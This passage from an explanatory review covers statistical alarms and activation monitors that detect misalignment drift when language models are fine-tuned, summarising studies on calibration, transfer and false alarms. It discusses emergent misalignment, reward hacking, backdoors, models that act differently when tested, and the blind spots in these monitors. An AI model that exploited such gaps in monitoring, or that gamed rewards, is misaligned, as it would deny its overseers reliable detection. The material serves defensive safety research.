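Using a separate alarm for each of the seven traits gives seven chances of a false alarm. To keep the total chance of a false alarm over 13 checkpoints to at most 5%, each CUSUM needs a threshold of log(7 × 13/0.05) ≈ 7.5, instead of the 5.6 needed for a single alarm. The estimated delay in detecting a jump of one standard deviation in a single trait then rises from 11 checkpoints to 15, which is longer than the run. For a jump of three standard deviations, it rises only from 1.2 checkpoints to 1.7.

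Monitoring fewer traits saves little time and can be risky. With three traits, the delay for the small jump would still be about 13 checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues tried a set of three traits that had the best worst-case performance on their calibration data (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness). On new datasets, this set missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

Combining the traits into one score, as their regressor does, avoids splitting the budget, but the regressor has to learn from dangerous examples as well as harmless ones. When the researchers left all harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration data, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in runs on such advice. When they also left out the extreme-sports dataset, it missed 68%. That left only three dangerous calibration checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the regressor missed every dangerous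 checkpoint in those three models.

The limit on the combined score needs its own test. Nghiem and colleagues chose theirs by fitting the regressor on two seeds and testing it on the third. They chose 6% over 5% because the share of dangerous checkpoints missed fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, while false alarms rose only from 1.4% to 2.2%. The 5% limit scored slightly better on their main measure, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. The definition of a dangerous checkpoint also changed with the limit, so part of the improvement at 6% may come from an easier task. This procedure tests the limit on new seeds but not on new datasets, so a developer who expects unfamiliar data should hold out whole datasets instead.

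### When the assumed distribution is wrong

CUSUM is only as good as the probability model behind its scores. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, shows how costly a poor one can be. The task was to notice, token by token, when a language model's answer began to include made-up content. Each token came with 33 measurements, such as the probability the model had given it. Itkin compared several detectors at the same false-alarm rate, one per 100 tokens:

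| Detector | Average delay, in tokens |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with Gaussian distributions | 41 |
| Linear classifier on each token | 31 |
| Nonlinear classifier on each token | 18 |
| Recurrent network that accumulates evidence | 11–13 |

The Gaussian CUSUM assumed that the 33 measurements were independent and normally distributed, and that assumption was wrong. Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. An engineer with limited time should therefore probably improve the trait score before the alarm rule.

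The delays for the recurrent network cover only the onsets it caught. At this false-alarm rate, every detector missed more than two-thirds of the onsets, and counting the misses raised the delay to 56–66 tokens. Itkin calculates a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, but derives it from the same Gaussian model that performed badly, so the true minimum could be quite different.

Adding up the seven traits' Gaussian scores as if they were independent would be the same mistake. It would count some of the evidence twice, because the traits' directions overlap. Formulas that correct for correlation over time may not help much in a short run. In Itkin's experiment, the standard correction overshot about tenfold because the detector usually went off before the correlation had faded. This is another reason to calibrate on whole runs.

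Another solution, also used by Hou and colleagues, is to design the alarm for the hardest case. Moushegian, Wu and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection*. They give the example of a hospital monitor that has learned the heart rates of typical stable and unstable patients, and so gives false alarms or reacts late for a patient with an unusual resting heart rate. A harmless run with an unusual seed is much like that patient. A rule designed for the hardest case can detect any change within the classes of distributions the designer has specified. But specifying the classes takes data, and a few dozen fine-tunes would probably support little more than an upper limit on harmless drift.

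### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An engineer who looks at the evidence after every checkpoint, and stops when it seems convincing, is more likely to get a false alarm than one who looks once. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence designed to be checked repeatedly. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If nothing is wrong, its average is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the resulting alarm rule, which is to stop when the e-process reaches 1/α. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 20. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that an ordinary p-value, by contrast, requires a sample size fixed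 in advance.

CUSUM's false-alarm bound comes from a running product of likelihood ratios, which is an e-process. Starting one e-process at each of the 13 checkpoints and averaging them gives almost exactly the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. Its threshold of 260 is 13 × 20.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested an e-process on a practical problem. Companies often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and the judge itself may change without notice. Li kept 200 answers with fixed human scores and had the current judge rescore one of them after every five new items. Only a change in the judge can alter its average disagreement with those human scores. If g(n) is the latest disagreement, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is its normal average, the evidence that the judge has become more lenient is

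W(n) = W(n−1) × [1 + λ(n)(g(n) − g₀)]

The size of the bet, λ(n), depends only on earlier readings. As long as the average disagreement stays at g₀, each factor averages 1, so W is an e-process whatever the shape of the distribution.

Li compared this with two alternatives on 60 simulated streams from each of two datasets, and the table gives the results for both. The subtle change was a real switch to a newer, slightly more lenient judge.

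| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Subtle change detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test, repeated at every reading | 75% / 67% | 73% / – |
| Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, compares a window of recent readings with the baseline at the 5% level. Its detections mean little because it also goes off in most unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley kept false alarms low, but it needed 60 unchanged streams for calibration and missed most of the subtle changes.

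A fine-tuning run offers much less data. Even for the largest change, Li's e-process needed a median of about 24 rescored answers on the first dataset, nearly twice the number of checkpoints in a typical run. (A trait reading averages 115 prompts and is far less noisy than one rescored answer, so the comparison is a little unfair.)

Seed noise is a bigger obstacle because it persists. An e-process is valid only if the next reading, given all the earlier ones, averages no more than its normal value. Li ensures this by picking the stored answers at random. In a training run, a harmless seed that raises one reading will tend to raise later ones too, so the e-process would count the same error repeatedly, as CUSUM does.

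A poor bet can also make an e-process useless. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the null hypothesis puts the probability of an event at 50%, the alternative puts it at 80%, and the true probability is 55%. The evidence against the null shrinks by about 14% per observation on average, even though the null is false. An alarm designed for severe drift could miss mild drift in the same way.

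E-processes are much better suited to the behavioural test that follows an alarm, because the tester can draw questions at random from a large pool, which makes the answers independent. Suppose the null hypothesis is a misalignment rate of at most 1% and the alternative is 6%. Each misaligned answer multiplies the evidence by 0.06/0.01 = 6, and each aligned answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.99 ≈ 0.95. The evidence reaches 20 after about 50 answers on average if the true rate is 6%, and after about 10 if it is 20%. The tester can check after every answer and stop as soon as the result is clear.

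### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose 1% of a company's fine-tuning runs go bad, and its monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 go bad and trigger 95 alarms. The other 9,900 trigger 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The next table shows how this percentage changes with the share of bad runs.

| Share of runs that go bad | Real alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 1% false-alarm rate |
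|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, so a company would have to keep its own records. It would need 99 benign runs to reach a 1% false-alarm rate by setting the alarm at the highest score among them.

This calculation uses the false-alarm rate per run, but studies often report it per reading. Itkin notes that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per token has about 120 chances to misfire in a typical answer. If those chances were independent, it would go off in 70% of clean answers. Similarly, a 2% rate per checkpoint could mean false alarms in 2% to 23% of 13-checkpoint runs, depending on how much they cluster in the same runs. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 held-out runs that stayed safe, which is encouraging but still compatible with a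 true rate of up to 22% per run.

When only one alarm in six is real, an alarm should pause the run and trigger a behavioural test, not cancel the run by itself. Nghiem and colleagues intend their monitor to work this way. If the test confirms 90% of the bad runs and wrongly confirms 5% of the good ones, about 86 real alarms and 25 false ones remain. Nearly four in five confirmed alarms would then be real, provided the monitor and the behavioural test don't tend to make the same mistakes. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 1 in 1,900 runs without one would be bad. That figure depends on the monitor actually catching 95% of bad runs.

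### A complete procedure

The following procedure combines these repairs. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the model, training settings, checkpoint schedule, prompts and layer. Store the original model's readings and repeat them in every later session. Any difference must come from the hardware or software, since the weights are the same.

2. Fine-tune the model on several harmful and several harmless datasets, and test its behaviour at each checkpoint. Fit the regressor to these runs, and use the harmless ones to estimate the normal curve of its score.

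3. Carry out 19 further harmless runs, spread over datasets that resemble the real one in subject and answer length. Measure how far each rises above the normal curve, and set the threshold at the highest value. With 13 checkpoints and 115 prompts, this takes about 28,000 prompts and no generated text, so nearly all the cost is in training.

4. Start with a simple limit on the current score. Replace it with CUSUM only if CUSUM catches more of the harmful runs, or catches them sooner, at the same false-alarm rate per run. With persistent seed noise, it may not.

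5. During the real run, read every checkpoint and keep all of them. Schreiber and Goldstein typically found the last safe checkpoint between steps 8 and 24 of a 40-step run, so saving only a few could leave nothing useful to return to.

6. When the score passes the threshold, pause training. Have the judge rescore a fixed set of stored answers first, as in Li's method, so that a change in the judge doesn't look like a change in the model. Then run the behavioural test as an e-process, with a maximum number of answers set in advance. Run one version on general questions and another on the training subject, and share the 5% limit between them. If the model can reason, test it with reasoning off as well as on, and count the answers it fails to finish. Kaplan found signs that discarding very long reasoning hides some of the drift.

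7. If the test confirms the problem, go back to a checkpoint from before the score began to climb, and test that checkpoint too. Then look for the harmful examples before training again. Further training on good data is a possible fallback. Wang and colleagues nearly realigned a model trained on insecure code in just 35 steps on correct health advice. But they suggest that good data on a different subject may mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while good data on the same subject does more to reverse the original training.

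8. If the test finds nothing, report how much it could have missed. With no misaligned answers out of 500, the true rate on that pool of questions could still be about 0.6%. Training can continue, but the final model should get a larger test.

9. Test the final model even if no alarm went off, and record the result. These records show how often runs go bad, and runs that pass can help to set the next threshold.

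## Does a calibrated monitor still work on another model or training method?

Calibration is the most laborious part of building an activation monitor, because it requires a set of fine-tuning runs whose behaviour has been tested. That work is easier to justify if developers can reuse the result. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor with a different training method, new models, longer runs and models that were already misaligned. The monitor could often still rank checkpoints by how dangerous they were, but the 6% alarm level was much less reliable.

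### From LoRA to full fine-tuning

The researchers applied their LoRA-calibrated monitors, unchanged, to 36 full fine-tuning runs on the same four models and three held-out datasets. Full fine-tuning and LoRA moved the activations in nearly the same direction. In the 24 runs on harmful advice, the cosine between the two drifts was at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. The monitors ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, and raised no false alarms. But they missed 83 of the 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%), compared with 1.8% under LoRA.

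Many of these misses happened because the predicted misalignment rates were too low. Lowering the alarm level from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the miss rate to 8.9%, while flagging 2.6% of the safe checkpoints. The researchers chose this level using the behavioural results of the runs they were testing, so a developer couldn't have known it in advance. Behavioural tests on a few full fine-tuning runs might be enough to find a better level.

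A lower level might not help with the number-sequence data. Under LoRA, this data never pushed a model's rate past 6%, but under full fine-tuning Llama's rate averaged 9.3% by the end. The monitor missed 23 dangerous checkpoints in Llama's number-sequence runs and 8 in Gemma's. Five other versions of the monitor, with different regressors or only the dominant axis as input, also missed 23 and 8, so they probably missed every dangerous checkpoint in those runs. This kind of training may barely move the trait readings. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since rates this low depend on a handful of answers.

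Changing the LoRA rank could cause a similar problem. From rank 4 to rank 128, the direction of drift hardly changed, but the average misalignment rate rose from 7% to 29%. A monitor calibrated at one rank may therefore need a new alarm level at another.

### Moving to a new model

Nghiem and colleagues also tried two larger models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Phi-4, each with about 14 billion parameters. They first used a regressor fitted to the four smaller models, then one fitted to each new model's own calibration runs. The table shows the results on 117 held-out checkpoints per model.

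| Model | Calibration runs from | Regressor | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Four smaller models | Random forest | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Four smaller models | Ridge | 0.936 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Same model | Random forest | 0.930 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | Four smaller models | Random forest | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |
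| Phi-4 | Same model | Random forest | 0.996 | 0% | 5.9% |

The random forest transferred from another model never raised an alarm on Qwen 14B, so it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. In a real run, a developer could easily mistake the lack of alarms for a sign of safety. Fine-tuning the new model once on data known to be harmful would reveal the problem.

It's hard to predict which new models a calibrated monitor will work well on. The monitor did much better on Phi-4 than on Qwen 14B, even though the calibration runs included a smaller Qwen 2.5 model and no Phi model. It's just as hard to predict which regressor will transfer best, since ridge regression did worst on the original four models but best on Qwen 14B without recalibration.

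One likely reason for the failure is that the same amount of drift corresponds to different amounts of misalignment in different models. In the extreme-sports experiment, harmful training moved Mistral's readings by about 23% of the base norm and Llama's by about 57%, yet Mistral ended up slightly more misaligned. Even harmless training moved Llama's readings by about 41%, much further than harmful training moved Mistral's. A regressor fitted to several models can't predict which of these scales a new model will follow.

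Adjusting the alarm level might avoid some of the recalibration. With a level of 5% instead of 6%, the borrowed ridge regressor would have missed 18.2% of Qwen 14B's dangerous checkpoints and flagged 3.2% of the safe ones. These rates are close to the random forest's after full recalibration, but the researchers again chose the level in hindsight.

The most useful traits also differ by model. The researchers removed each trait in turn and measured how much worse the monitor ranked checkpoints from held-out calibration datasets. Harmlessness mattered most in Llama, honesty in Mistral and helpfulness in Qwen 7B. Honesty came sixth of seven in both Llama and Qwen, even though a monitor using honesty alone caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints in the main test. It may have ranked low because the other traits contain the same information, so a low rank doesn't show that a trait is useless.

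The datasets' effects were more consistent. Those that caused the most misalignment in the smaller models generally did so in the 14-billion-parameter models too, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.93, so a developer could use a small model to choose calibration datasets for a larger one.

### Longer runs

For longer runs, Nghiem and colleagues trained the four original models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples. One dataset contained risky financial advice, and the other was Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset that had caused many false alarms.

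This test used a different alarm, a logistic classifier that estimates the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous. Its inputs are the distance along the dominant axis, the step number, and the distance divided by the step number. Calibration also included a long harmless run.

This alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint. It flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. The same type of classifier did worse when it used all seven trait readings instead of the single distance, flagging 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints. This reverses the result for short runs, where seven readings worked better than one. A classifier with more inputs can probably pick up more patterns that hold only in the calibration runs.

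The good results depend on the alarm's 50% probability threshold. At 60%, the alarm would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 40% it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones. The experiments also included only one harmful dataset, which caused misalignment fairly early. If harmful drift built up slowly over hundreds of steps, the classifier might classify it as the ordinary drift of a long run.

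A run of 626 steps is short compared with the post-training that turns a base model into a finished assistant. Wang and colleagues expected that crosscoders might have to replace ordinary sparse autoencoders for training on that scale. Trait directions may need replacing too, but nobody seems to have tested how long they stay accurate.

### Models that start out misaligned

In nine runs on models that were already misaligned when training began, the monitor failed to go off at any alarm level from 5% to 30%. This is probably because it measures drift from the start of the run, so an already misaligned model begins with a drift of zero.

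When the researchers recalibrated the monitor on misaligned starting models, it had the opposite problem and flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones, at all levels up to 15%. A level of 22% was one of the better compromises. There, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. But the researchers also used that level to define "dangerous", so a model that gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time would have counted as safe.

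This is a practical problem for companies that fine-tune a model in several rounds. If the first round makes the model misaligned, a monitor given a new baseline for the second round will include that misalignment in what counts as normal. The company could instead measure every round against the original, trusted model, though this would need its own calibration. A company that starts from someone else's fine-tuned model may have no trusted original, so it should test the model's behaviour thoroughly before training.

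### What does the calibration data have to contain?

The monitor's low error rates in the main test may depend heavily on the medical calibration dataset, which contained bad advice, as did two of the three held-out datasets. Nghiem and colleagues examined this by leaving out each of the four calibration datasets in turn and predicting its results from the other three. Without the medical data, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Mistral's worst result came from leaving out the school mathematics data, when the monitor missed all nine dangerous checkpoints.

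The monitor doesn't necessarily need to have seen bad advice, though. In the test from the previous section that left out all harmful-advice data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints when calibration included extreme sports and 68% when it didn't. The number of dangerous checkpoints left for calibration seems to explain much of the difference:

| Model | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, with sports | Missed | Dangerous calibration checkpoints, without sports | Missed |
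|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |

Mistral had already become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code and on the dataset where some answers comply with harmful requests. Those runs gave its regressor plenty of dangerous examples, even though none involved advice.

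The two zeros in the table follow from how a random forest works. It predicts a misalignment rate by averaging rates from its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest one in that data. If no calibration checkpoint exceeded 6%, the alarm cannot go off, however much the activations change. Developers should therefore check that each model became clearly misaligned in several calibration runs. If it didn't, the runs need more harmful data or stronger training.

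These results are fairly encouraging about unfamiliar subjects but provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of drift. The harmful datasets mostly produce the same broad misbehaviour, and the same 72 questions measure it. Nghiem and colleagues don't claim that their monitor would catch a hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Their 115 prompts would probably not contain the trigger, so the readings might not change. Nghiem and colleagues also leave open whether the monitor would work on models that behave differently when they detect a test.

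As a precaution, a separate alert could flag any checkpoint whose readings fall outside the range of the calibration runs. Such a checkpoint might be harmless, but the regressor's prediction for it would be unreliable. The alert would still miss drift that leaves all seven readings unchanged.

### Do harmful fine-tunes change the same parts of a model?

If different harmful datasets change a model in the same way, a monitor calibrated on one should be more likely to detect the others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared changes in attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports.

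For each copy, they found the direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones at layer 23. They then inserted the output of one attention head from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this turned the activations towards that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers.

Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the top heads were random, the chance of even one appearing in all three lists would be about 1 in 1,000. But this comparison overstates the evidence for a link to misalignment, because some heads may have a large effect at layer 23 after any kind of fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly trained copy the same way would show whether these three are specific to misalignment.

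The heads do affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the copy wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misalignment rate | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
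| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent, so the lower rates don't simply reflect a broken model. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one copy to another restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

This is decent evidence of a shared mechanism, but it comes from one small model, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. All three directions also came from the same answers, written by the medical copy, which may have made the copies look more alike. The result would help explain why extreme-sports data substituted well for advice data in Nghiem and colleagues' calibration. It gives no reason to expect a monitor to transfer between models, since another model has different heads.

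### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all the evidence on activation monitors comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. Nghiem and colleagues consider it an open question whether reinforcement learning causes the same pattern of drift. Studies that track trait readings across reinforcement-learning checkpoints are hard to find, so the evidence on this kind of training is mostly indirect.

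The most promising evidence concerns weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a rank-1 part of the weight change accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This part grew roughly linearly during training, so later checkpoints could be predicted from early ones. The pattern held across eight models and seven training algorithms. Extrapolating from early checkpoints made training as much as 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance.

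If a model's disposition changed along the same straight path, a monitor could estimate where it would end up long before the run finished, much earlier than any warning measured so far. But the study measured reasoning, and a change that barely improves reasoning scores could still matter a lot for safety. Taking trait readings at the same checkpoints would show whether they also change linearly.

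Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating and describes probes (small classifiers trained on activations) that detect the cheating as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be valuable. A developer could also run the probes on a fixed set of tasks at every checkpoint and apply an alarm rule to the share of tasks flagged.

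A theory of which traits training strengthens would help developers decide what to monitor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. If the framework could predict how quickly a trait will spread, it would also help developers tune CUSUM, which needs an estimate of the readings after a change.

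Drift of this kind may not occur in every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to please its grader. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 in a small course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and could not. One small replication doesn't settle the matter, but Olmo 3's developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, so outside researchers could take trait readings from them.

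Whatever the training method, rewarding a model for low readings is risky because training against a monitor can weaken it.

### How developers use activation monitors now

Large developers already use activations to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, after which human responders can step in. This resembles the approach recommended for fine-tuning, where an activation alarm leads to a closer check, but OpenAI's system monitors models in use inside the company rather than comparing checkpoints of a training run.

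Anthropic is also putting more effort into such monitoring. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

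Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. On monitoring in general, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.
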